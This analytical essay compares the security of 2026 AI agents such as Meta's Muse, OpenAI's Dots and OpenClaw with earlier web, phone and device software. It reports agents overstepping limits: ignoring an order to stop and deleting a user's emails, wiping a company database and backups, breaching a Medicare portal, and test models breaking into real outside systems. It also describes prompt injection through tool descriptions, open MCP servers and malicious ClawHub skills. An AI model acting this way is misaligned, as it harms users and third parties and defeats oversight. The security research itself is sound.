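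The three cases also overlap. ERP systems moved onto the web and picked up its flaws, including SQL injection, and cameras have web pages for their settings. But the debt lasted for a different reason in each case. Websites had thousands of untrained authors, ERP customers could not accept the downtime, and many devices had no one left to write a patch. The pattern may therefore fail in a fourth case where none of these reasons applies.

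### Two products that grew fast with limits built in

Apple's iPhone and Google's Chrome browser both attracted huge numbers of users quickly, and both restricted what outside code could do.

At first, every iPhone application ran with full privileges, so a flaw in any of them gave an attacker the whole phone. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin pointed this out in October 2007 in *The Proper Benefit of an iPhone Design Mistake* (2007). But all of those applications were Apple's own. The next day Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, announced that outside developers would get their tools in February. In his letter, reprinted in Elmer-DeWitt's *Steve Jobs* (2007), Jobs said Apple needed the time because it was trying to open the phone to developers and protect its users from malware at once.

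In the meantime, a software update moved most of the major applications out of the all-powerful account. According to Cult of Mac, the update put them in one shared account, so an attacker who broke into one application could still reach the others. When Apple opened the phone to outside apps, it let owners install them only from its own store, and it reviewed each app first.

*A Survey of Mobile Malware in the Wild* (Felt, Finifter and colleagues, 2011) covers every known family of malware that spread on three phone systems between January 2009 and June 2011. There were 24 for Nokia's Symbian, 18 for Google's Android and four for the iPhone. All four iPhone families spread only among phones whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions, and none came through the App Store. Google did not review Android apps before listing them.

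These counts don't adjust for how many phones of each kind were in use, and Felt and colleagues offer another explanation for Apple's success. More than half of the 46 families made money by sending texts to premium-rate numbers. iPhone owners had to confirm every text, while apps on Android and Symbian could send them silently, so criminals may have found iPhones unprofitable. In that case, a limit Apple built into the phone would still have protected users, but it would have been the confirmation requirement rather than the review.

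Chrome had its main restriction, a sandbox, when it was released in 2008. *Browser Security* (Reis, Barth and Pizano, 2009) describes how its engineers split the browser in two. One part handles files and network connections with the user's full authority. The other, the rendering engine, reads web pages inside the sandbox, which prevents it from opening the user's files. Barth, Jackson and Reis (2008) had found that about 70% of the most serious browser vulnerabilities were in the rendering engine, so the sandbox covered the part most likely to fail.

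Chrome also checked for updates every five hours and installed them in the background. The team tried each update on a fraction of users before sending it to everyone. Frei reported in *New Browser Security Paper* (2009) that after 21 days, 97% of Chrome users had the newest version, compared with 85% of Firefox users. The figures exclude anyone still on an older major version, and Frei's co-author worked for Google, but the gap is still large.

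Market pressure affected Chrome as well. Its engineers left plug-ins such as Flash outside the sandbox because plug-ins needed direct access to the computer, and people would not use a browser that could not show YouTube.

### What differed

Apple and Google each owned the whole platform, so they could choose one default for everybody, and Google could send a repair to nearly all its users in three weeks without persuading anyone to install it. No company could do that for the web's millions of scripts or for a camera whose chip, software and brand came from three different firms. Apple was also in an unusually strong position because developers were writing unofficial iPhone apps before it allowed outside apps. It could probably impose rules without driving them away, but the makers of less popular platforms may not be able to.

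Speed does not separate the good cases from the bad ones. Clark and colleagues calculated that about 10% of Firefox's code changed every 42 days under rapid release, yet this did not make the browser more vulnerable. Mozilla released often but still gave each version six weeks of development, six of stabilisation and six of testing.

Owning the platform is not enough to secure it, though. Microsoft owned both Windows and Internet Explorer when it was competing with Netscape in the 1990s. An engineer who worked on Internet Explorer recalls in *Talent Isn't a Security Strategy*, a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, that Microsoft used ActiveX to open parts of Windows to websites, with little more than a confirmation box for protection. Nokia ran a review-and-signing scheme for Symbian, but at least five of the 24 Symbian malware families passed it. An owner's control can also hinder security.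 Apple requires iPhone browsers to use its own browser engine and has cited security as a reason. Computer Weekly reports that the UK's competition regulator found rival engines about as secure and thought Apple's rule could stop their makers from issuing security updates more often.

The two successes were chosen because they went well, so they are no fairer a sample than the three failures. A better test would take every product that grew fast in some period, score each for central control and strictness of defaults, and compare their records, as Geddes did with countries. Until someone does that, the successes suggest adding a condition to the predictions, that flaws should last longest where no single owner can both set the defaults and deliver the repairs.

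An AI assistant that runs on its maker's servers is like Chrome, because the maker can repair it for everyone at once. A free agent that people install themselves and connect to tools from many suppliers is more like the early web. A product that reuses well-designed code also doesn't automatically get that code's update system. According to Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), many browsers with built-in agents use versions of Chromium, the open-source code under Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches.

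### The claim that agents repeat the 1990s

Many security specialists have already compared AI agents to the early web. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) quotes Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, as saying "It's the '90s all over again" after his team demonstrated attacks on several companies' agents at Black Hat in August 2025. In SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026), Corbridge, whose company sells security for agents, compares them to the early web, when SQL injection was everywhere. Trent (2026), in *We Are Building AI Agents Faster Than We Can Secure Them*, thinks companies are repeating the mistakes of early cloud computing, only faster.

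These commentators agree about the resemblance but not about its cause. At the same conference, Wendy Nather of the password company 1Password described a new group of people making the mistakes her generation had made. Upwind's *We've Been Here Before and We Knew It Was Coming* calls that too generous, arguing that the people deploying agents knew the risks and that the market rewarded them for going ahead. Training would help if Nather is right but would change little if Upwind is. Unmitigated Risk blames gaps between teams, which even Google's excellent engineers cannot close without a formal process.

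Unmitigated Risk and Upwind also disagree about how the earlier period ended. Unmitigated Risk credits safer defaults for the decline of SQL injection. Upwind, which sells monitoring tools, credits a shift towards watching what happens inside networks, after computer worms such as Code Red had done enough damage to justify the cost. Its account may be right for worms, but monitoring can only reveal an injection attack, not fix the faulty query.

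None of these accounts compares how often flaws occur in agents and in older software at the same age, or looks at products that avoided the problem. Unmitigated Risk describes a four-stage cycle in which companies rush to ship, debt builds up, an incident forces a change, and security becomes a selling point. It places agents in the second stage, but it gives no way to tell when one stage ends and the next begins, so almost any course of events would fit. Chrome more or less started at the last stage, though perhaps only because earlier browsers had already been through the others. Trent's claim that agents speed up the pattern could be tested by comparing how long each technology took to go from first release to widespread fixes, but he doesn't give those dates.

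Comparing specific mechanisms is more useful. Trail of Bits matched attacks on browser agents to specific older web attacks, and proposed extending to agents the rule that stops one website from reading another's data. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) separates the operating system defences that work for agents unchanged from those that need adapting, and identifies some agent capabilities that remain insecure by design. An old flaw can therefore return in a form that the old fix does not address, which is also David C's worry about prompt injection.

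## Do the makers of AI agents face the same commercial pressures?

Anderson's argument about network effects, lock-in and the race to be first came from the software market of the 1990s. The makers of AI agents compete in a market with some of the same features, so two of the predictions should already be visible: adoption should be faster than review and patching, and the people who decide to ship should bear little of the loss from security failures.

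### The race for users

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send email, book travel and make purchases, on 8 September 2026, at first only in the United States. In ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), an Associated Press reporter asked whether people would use it. Within six weeks, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is an average of over 220,000 accounts a day, although some people may have tried Muse only once.

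OpenAI replied on 29 September with Dots, agents that keep working while their users are away. It launched more than 20 products at the same event, including Dots (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Each Dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). At first, individual subscribers needed a plan costing $100 a month. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to people paying $20 a month and to users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

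The makers of AI agents have strong financial reasons to hurry. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year, more than it planned, and is struggling to raise $20 billion even after lowering its target. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps (Bell, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, 2026). Meta released a new version of the model behind Muse in the same week that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made major announcements (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026).

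Personal agents also create lock-in. Muse remembers its user's goals, friends and habits, and Dots keep their memory across ChatGPT, Slack and Teams. Anyone who moves to a rival has to reconnect every account and teach the new agent what the old one had learned. An early user may therefore be worth far more to a company than the subscription fee, which would help explain why Meta offers most of Muse for free.

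Unlike the software Anderson described, agents are expensive to run for each extra customer. Adam Fry, who heads ChatGPT's consumer business, had called their abilities "compute-heavy" and said that offering them to most people would require a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI says it has now made that breakthrough with GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. Computing costs therefore probably did more than security concerns to slow the release of Dots, and the delay gave OpenAI nine weeks with a smaller group of users in which to find faults. As running costs fall, they will do less to slow releases. OpenAI measured the saving with LifeVal, its own test of how well agents do jobs such as ordering groceries. That test would not necessarily show whether a cheaper model is easier to trick.

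Safety concerns sometimes delay a release. OpenAI postponed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons less than a day before it unveiled Dots, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). But OpenAI still launched Dots on GPT-6 Astra, which CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* describes as released earlier that month.

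### What the companies said about unsolved risks

OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, complained that the launch post included too little about prompt injection. It mostly referred readers to the system card, or safety document, for an earlier product. Soon afterwards OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem". The blog post *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (mbgsec, 2025) reproduced his statement and objected that OpenAI's earlier training against such attacks had made no difference to attackers, and that engineering could do more.

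OpenAI repeated the admission in December 2025, when it said that some ways of attacking AI browsers were probably here to stay, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. On its page about protecting Atlas, it calls prompt injection an open challenge. In February 2026 it added warning labels for risky actions and a Lockdown Mode that can switch off features such as web browsing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection*. That August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported results from the system card for GPT-5.6. Attacks typed directly into the chat rarely succeeded, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, which agents rely on to do their work, succeeded more often.

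*Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta's public launch announcement, promised "no learning curve" and described Muse's protections as the first of their kind. The warnings were in a long engineering post linked from the announcement, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta, wrote that any such agent "will still make mistakes" and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the data it reads. He also admitted that letting Muse run unattended on his colleagues' inboxes and calendars had not always gone as planned.

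This candour is a change from the 1990s. An online shop in 1999 did not tell its customers that its database might be open to attack, and often did not know. A careful Muse user can learn that the risk exists but still can't tell whether Dots are safer, so the problem Akerlof described remains. The companies are also recording a flaw and shipping anyway, as Sistany describes. Prompt injection still counts as security debt even though no complete fix exists, because a maker can limit what an agent may reach in the meantime.

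### Can review and repair keep up?

The patching half of the prediction looks wrong for agents that run on their makers' servers. In December 2025, OpenAI's own testers found a new class of prompt injection attack against Atlas. The company responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). In November 2026, OpenAI also switched some Dots tasks to different models without asking users to install anything. By contrast, an ERP customer with quarterly shutdowns would take about 75 days to install a fix, and the owner of a forgotten TV box would never install one.

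Central control also means that one error can reach every user. If 10 million users each received one hostile email a month and the agent's defences stopped 99.9% of them, 10,000 attacks a month would still succeed. The maker could block the next wave within hours of noticing, but could not recall an email that the agent had already sent.

The part of the prediction about review is harder to judge because companies rarely publish the share of agents or connections that someone has checked. Meta did a good deal of checking before it launched Muse. Its staff had used Muse since early 2026, and outside researchers had attacked it in a private bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. On launch day, Meta opened the bounty to everyone, offering up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user and up to $300,000 for the most serious reports. These sums are generous, but a thief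 could also make $300,000 by taking $1 from each of 3% of 10 million users.

Reviewers would struggle with the number of app combinations. Even if OpenAI checked each of the 4,000 apps that Dots can use, there would still be about 8 million pairs, and an agent with access to both apps in a pair can carry private data from one to the other. Muse can also write its own connectors to services that Meta has not integrated, and Meta cannot review that code in advance because it does not exist until the user needs it.

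Both companies therefore rely on checks when the agent tries to act. In Muse, a separate program called the Sentinel must approve anything the agent sends to the internet, and it asks the user about sensitive steps. The agent never sees the user's real passwords. OpenAI describes a similar check in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), along with rules that users can set. These defences are outside the model, and the tutorials for early web developers contained nothing like them.

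Users decide how much access to give Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, and can let it read their email with or without letting it send any. Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests reflexively, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Someone who approves 20 harmless requests a day approves 600 a month and could easily miss a single malicious one.

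People run open-source agents such as OpenClaw on their own computers, so nobody can change the default for existing users or install a patch for them. The prediction about slow repairs is most likely to hold for these agents.

### Who caused the incidents, and who paid?

An agent can do harm because an outsider attacks it, the people running it make a mistake, or the model does something they did not want. Most of the cases below combine a mistake by the people running the agent with unwanted behavior by the model.

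| Incident in 2026 | Apparent cause | Who bore the harm |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes its user's emails (February) | The agent carried on after an order to stop | The user |
| An agent deletes a company's database and backups (April) | The agent's conduct, with access broad enough to destroy both | The company |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal (June) | The agent's conduct | The Australian government |
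| Claude models break into outside systems in four tests | A misconfigured test, then reckless conduct by the models | The owners of those systems |
| Meta's model breaks into another company in a test | A contractor's misconfiguration, then the model's conduct | The other company |

Lambert (2026) recounts the two deletions in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*. The user who lost emails was Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta and was running OpenClaw. Axios describes the lost data as files on her Mac. In the April case, a company founder said that a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus had wiped the company's entire live database and all its backups with one request to a cloud provider. Lambert blames a design in which only an instruction restrained the agent. On that view the flaw was foreseeable, since the founder could have kept the backups out of the agent's reach, as least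 privilege requires.

In June, one of OpenAI's agents got into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by mid-October, most of them from May or June.

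*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how the company's Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration only in part, because it judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

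Meta gave a similar explanation in August, which Willison (2026) quotes. Irregular, an independent testing company, had mistakenly given a Muse Spark model access to the internet, and the model exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. The news came a day after Meta launched its first coding agent, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The companies hit by these break-ins had not chosen to take part in a test, just as the websites that Mirai flooded had not bought insecure cameras.

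The three older histories mostly involved outside attackers, but no outside attacker appears to have caused any of these five incidents. Attackers do target agents, and OpenAI says in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person into helping. An AI company can find its own model's misconduct in its logs, but a user whose agent forwards a document to a stranger may never know.

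These accounts also don't give a total financial loss. The known harm is mostly lost data and intrusions, and in the Medicare case it was small. The evidence for the prediction about who bears the losses is therefore thin, but it supports the prediction, since users, customers and strangers bore the immediate harm. The makers have faced investigations and bad publicity and paid bounties. Meta does advertise one form of compensation, purchase protection from Link, a payment service run by Stripe. It covers damaged or lost goods, price drops and returns, but Meta's announcement does not mention purchases that an attacker tricks the agent into making.

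Some makers now let outsiders examine them, which ERP vendors and camera brands seldom did. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI agreed to admit assessors from four organisations, including METR, but *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) reserves the company's right to redact confidential information and ask for delays. Such access makes it harder for these companies to hide what they know but does not make them pay for the harm.

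### What US regulators are asking

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

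The FTC is relying on its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices, so the companies' launch statements matter legally. A company that has publicly called prompt injection unsolved is harder to accuse of deceiving its customers about it. Some of the candour may therefore be legal caution, and a warning in a long engineering post may protect the company more than the user. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. If that happens, the FTC will have shifted some of the cost of poor security back to a company that decides when to release its products.

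## Do AI agents ship with the flaws of earlier software?

Attackers can sometimes exploit flaws in the software around an agent's model instead of manipulating the model itself. That software checks who is connecting, opens files, runs commands and stores passwords, and programmers have made mistakes in all of these tasks for decades. Outsiders can rarely inspect the agents that Meta and OpenAI run on their own servers, so most of the evidence comes from two open projects. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The other is OpenClaw, the free agent that people run on their own computers.

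### How an agent connects to its tools

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. An MCP connection has three parts. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. The client is the part of the host that manages the connection. The server offers tools, such as access to a calendar or a database.

Suppose Lena asks her assistant to move a dentist's appointment:

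1. The client asks the calendar server which tools it has. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it needs.
2. The host adds the descriptions to the text that the model reads.
3. The model chooses the tool for moving appointments and fills in the new time, and the client sends this to the server.
4. The server changes the calendar and returns a result, which the model also reads.

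The second step has no close equivalent in older software. Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design* that the model reads tool descriptions as trusted context before it decides what to do. Unlike a printer's manual, which has no effect on the printer, a tool's description can change what an agent does, so a dishonest server could include its own instruction there. Under the June 2025 version of MCP, host makers were supposed to distrust descriptions unless they came from a trusted server, but the model still has to read a description to use the tool.

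A server can run on the user's own computer or on the internet. The host starts a local server, which other computers cannot reach. Anyone can send requests to a remote server, so it needs a login.

### Why MCP logins are still optional

The first version of MCP did not require logins for remote servers, which made sense for a protocol that connected programs on one computer. In March 2025 its maintainers added rules based on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Lena would log in to her calendar service and approve her assistant's request for access. The service would then give the assistant a token, a code that allows only the access she approved.

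| Version | Main change to the login rules |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No login requirement |
| March 2025 | OAuth rules added, with a recommendation that clients can register themselves |
| June 2025 | Each token works for one server only |
| November 2025 | Self-registration becomes a fallback |
| July 2026 | Self-registration marked for removal; clients must check which login service sent a reply, if the reply names one |

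A developer normally registers an application with a service by hand before it can ask users for access. That is impractical when hundreds of different agents may want to connect to the same server, so MCP let any client register itself automatically through dynamic client registration. But an attacker can also register a client and then try to get a user to approve it.

The July 2026 check addresses attacks that confuse a client about which login service it is talking to. The maintainers' announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains that these attacks are a bigger problem for MCP because one client connects to many servers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), self-registration is still available for login services that do not support the newer method, and the maintainers now keep any deprecated feature for at least twelve months. PHP's developers made a similar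 compromise when they kept the old database functions alongside the safe ones for eleven years.

Authorisation is optional in the current Model Context Protocol standard (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026), as it was in the March 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The strict requirements apply only to developers who choose to support it, so a remote server with no login can comply with the standard. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly describes OAuth as mandatory for remote connections from March 2025.

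Padilla says many servers are insecure because of this history. The usual command for creating a server produces one without a login, and popular hosting platforms give it a public address. Padilla wants OAuth on by default, so that developers would have to choose to remove it.

### Two measurements of remote servers

Zhou and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection, and 7,973 replied as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 of these, and all but one were real MCP servers.

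Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without a login. Another 29.00% relied on a fixed key or token, which works like a shared password, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, where any visitor could look up more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, phone numbers and physical addresses.

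The researchers also tested the login process on 119 of the 2,428 servers with OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server tested. Flaws in self-registration affected 96.6% of the 119. The sample was unusual because the researchers tested only servers that allowed self-registration and had to leave out 316 behind strict company access controls, which were probably better protected. The result therefore doesn't show that every MCP login is flawed.

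Of the tested servers, 68% also had access to another service, such as a user's account on a code-sharing site. This creates the risk of a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that an attacker tricks into misusing them. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns developers about this problem.

Padilla, an independent researcher, tested MCP servers for other vulnerabilities as well as missing logins. He collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including public lists of MCP servers, scanned them four times in July 2026, and confirmed 640 different servers. He tested 414 of them with a program that sent harmless versions of known attacks, then checked the most serious results by hand. He found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, 19 of which were public when he wrote. Of the 414 servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth.

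That figure is more than twice Zhou and colleagues' 40.55%, but the two percentages measure different things.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No login or key of any kind | 40.55% of 7,973 servers | 23% (106 of 464 servers in one scan) |
| No OAuth | 69.55% of 7,973 servers | 91.8% of 414 servers |

Padilla's 91.8% includes servers that asked for a fixed key, so he overstates his finding when he later calls them all unauthenticated. He does note that many of the keys were empty or easy to guess. The rest of the gap probably arises because he excluded from his tests any server that answered the opening message by demanding a login, as a well-protected server would. Zhou and colleagues' figures are therefore the better guide to remote servers in general. Neither study covers local servers, which may be the majority.

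This case fits the prediction that exposure follows the default setting. The standard makes logins optional, the usual setup command leaves them out, and about two in five remote servers have no login.

Padilla's repeated scans also offer some evidence on whether abandoned installations stay exposed for years. Between 21 and 24 July, 193 of 464 servers (41.6%) disappeared. Many were probably experiments that someone switched off, whereas owners leave forgotten cameras running. A few may have been laptops that were temporarily offline. Padilla takes the turnover as evidence that developers publish servers without a security review, but a carefully reviewed server could also disappear quickly.

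The 41 servers he rated critical lasted longer, and only nine (22%) disappeared. That is still fast, since losing 22% every three days would leave only about 8% after a month, although the servers that survive longest are likely to be in regular use. So the prediction looks wrong for most remote servers, but Padilla's scans covered only ten days, which is too short to tell how many of the dangerous ones will still be there in a few years. He also found abandoned projects whose servers were still running.

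### The rise of OpenClaw

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, trace OpenClaw to a weekend project that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released as Clawdbot in November 2025. Users message it through services such as WhatsApp, and it acts on their computer with the full permissions of their user account. It became OpenClaw on 29 January 2026. Within four days, 60,000 people had starred it (publicly bookmarked it) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and by 3 March it was the most-starred software project there. By late April it had about 3 million monthly users.

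The project grew much faster than its organisation. In its early months as a community project, it had no security response team, and nobody was required to review the add-ons that strangers published for it. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and a foundation was to take over the project.

OpenClaw receives its instructions through a component called the gateway. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so a standard installation was not open to the internet. But the gateway trusted any connection from that computer, including those from a web browser, so a page the user visited could try to connect. Many owners also removed the default protection, deliberately or by mistake, when they installed OpenClaw on a rented server or in Docker, a tool for running programs in separate packages.

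The best-known flaw of February 2026 was CVE-2026-25253. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, explain that OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29 accepted a gateway address from a link, connected to it without asking, and sent it the user's access token. One click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the agent and, through it, the computer. Li and colleagues use the same CVE number for the attack through a visited web page, which looks like a separate flaw. In another vulnerability, rated 9.9 out of 10, the gateway accepted a program's own claim to be an administrator.

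In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 602 advisories that the project published between 31 January and 15 May, nearly six a day. They recovered the flawed code for 446 of these, of which 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity.

The large number of reported flaws partly reflects attention. OpenClaw was famous, its code was public, and it published its flaws, whereas a company with secret code can fix the same mistakes without telling anyone. The total also depends on how flaws are counted. Li and colleagues cite public trackers that listed only a little over 100 advisories by April. The WordPress core had six vulnerabilities in all of 2025. It is an older and much more settled program, so the comparison supports the idea that young products have more flaws but is little evidence about agents in particular.

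### How many OpenClaw installations are exposed?

Estimates from March 2026 range from hundreds to half a million because they count different things. Li and colleagues report that live checks found more than 500,000 installations reachable from the internet. Of these, more than 30,000 had serious security risks, and more than 15,000 were vulnerable to known attacks that let outsiders run code. The security journalist Brian Krebs, whom Zheng and colleagues cite, found hundreds of administration pages that exposed complete configuration files, including passwords for other services. A gateway that is reachable from the internet but requires a strong password would be counted only in the 500,000.

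Even the first count is doubtful. It would mean about one exposed installation for every six monthly users, which seems high for a program that by default accepts connections only from its own computer. Scanners count internet addresses, and the same installation can appear under several, as Antonakakis and colleagues found with Mirai's infected devices. The number of installations open to known attacks also rises each time someone publishes a new flaw and falls as owners update.

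These counts are more than eight months old, so they cannot show how many installations are exposed in December 2026. The software has improved. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary on a news site devoted to the project, reports that the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in a review for OpenClaw, none of them critical and two high-severity. OpenClaw's developers fixed all those that needed action, in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. This is encouraging after twelve critical advisories in the spring, though a single review covers less than many outsiders do in months of work. Owners of older versions remain exposed until they update.

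Some of the defaults have not improved. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, reports that version 2.0 came with its sandbox for untrusted code switched off and added a dedicated but unencrypted store for passwords and keys. The update was mainly meant to make OpenClaw easier to install and use, and its developers postponed the more complicated settings so that people could start talking to the agent sooner. Anderson's account of markets that reward early adoption predicts this choice. In November, Perry's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (2026) was still warning companies about the agent's access.

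Other companies' products can weaken the defaults further. Nvidia's NemoClaw, a tool for setting up OpenClaw, configured a model server on the user's computer to accept connections from any network address without a login. An attacker could use this access to add lasting instructions to everything the agent's model read. In August 2026, ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* reported that a fix existed for Mac and Linux computers but not for Windows.

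OpenClaw's users complicate the prediction about defaults. The agent can ask for approval before it runs a command, but users can tell it to always allow a type of command. Li and colleagues report that Microsoft found most users did so for convenience, whereas Mirai's victims never changed their default passwords. The likely reason for the difference is that a camera owner gains nothing by changing the password, while approving every command interrupts an OpenClaw user many times a day. The prediction should therefore cover only defaults that cause the user little inconvenience.

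### One program under many brands

Several companies build their products on OpenClaw, much as makers of cheap cameras build theirs on software kits. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested five of these products in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*. Zhipu AI's AutoClaw installs on a desktop computer in one click, and Tencent's QClaw works through the messaging service WeChat. Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Volcano Engine sell versions that run in the cloud.

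Wang and colleagues ran 205 test attacks against OpenClaw and these products and found substantial weaknesses in all six agents. The software around the model made a large difference. With the same model, Kimi K2.5, attempts to spread from one computer to others on its network succeeded 8% of the time in OpenClaw and 67% in Moonshot's KimiClaw.

A flaw in OpenClaw's own code could therefore affect all these brands. The companies that run cloud versions can update every customer at once, but a desktop version is patched only after its maker adopts OpenClaw's fix and the owner then installs it.

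### Who checks the skills?

An agent skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that adds an ability to an agent. A skill for filing expenses might explain where to find the receipts, which form to fill in and whom to email. OpenClaw's users share skills through a public registry called ClawHub. At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there.

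Criminals soon began uploading malicious skills to ClawHub. In February 2026 the security firm Koi Security found 341 among the 2,857 skills there, or about 12%, and later reports put the total at 1,184. Many of the malicious skills showed fake error messages that persuaded users to install a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another batch, including two programs that steal data from Macs.

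*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub's listings almost doubled in 91 days, from 33,399 in March to 65,175 in June. In June, 77.86% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment. This is only a rough sign of how many received any scrutiny, because people can star a skill without reading it or read it without leaving a trace. Of the skills that the researchers could read, 85% contained text suggesting powerful access, such as running commands or using the network. The researchers searched for keywords, which can't show what a skill would actually do.

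Checking each new skill was possible. The registry grew by 31,776 listings in 13 weeks. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would have taken about 5,300 hours, or roughly ten people working full time. At an hour each, it would have taken about 61 people. Apple reviewed every iPhone app from the start, but it had income from selling the phones. A free project has no obvious source of money for reviewers, and users can't tell whether a registry's listings are reviewed carefully until something goes wrong.

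ClawHub relied on three automated scanners instead. One uses a language model, one searches the files for suspicious patterns, and the third, VirusTotal, combines the results of many antivirus programs. Each covered at least 97% of the registry, but their verdicts often conflicted. Of the 61,990 skills that all three scanned, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three agreed on only 446 of those.

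To find out which scanner was right, two researchers read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and settled disagreements by discussion. They decided that 69 needed a closer look.

| Scanner | Share of the reviewers' flagged cases it caught | Share of its own warnings the reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% |
| Pattern search | 21.67% | 74.84% |

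Xiong and Zhang weighted these percentages to represent a pool of only 276 skills, those whose files exactly matched a March archive. That is less than half a percent of the skills that all three scanners covered, and it excludes any that had changed since March, so the results may not hold for the whole registry. A reviewer's flag meant a concern worth a person's time, which could be a privacy problem in a non-malicious skill, so the scanners may do better against outright malware. But the gaps are large, and the reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had marked.

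Adoption at ClawHub almost certainly outran close review by people. Automated scanning kept up, since nearly every skill had a result, but on this evidence it is a poor substitute for human review. The other half of the prediction, about patching, can't be tested for OpenClaw without figures for how quickly its owners install updates.

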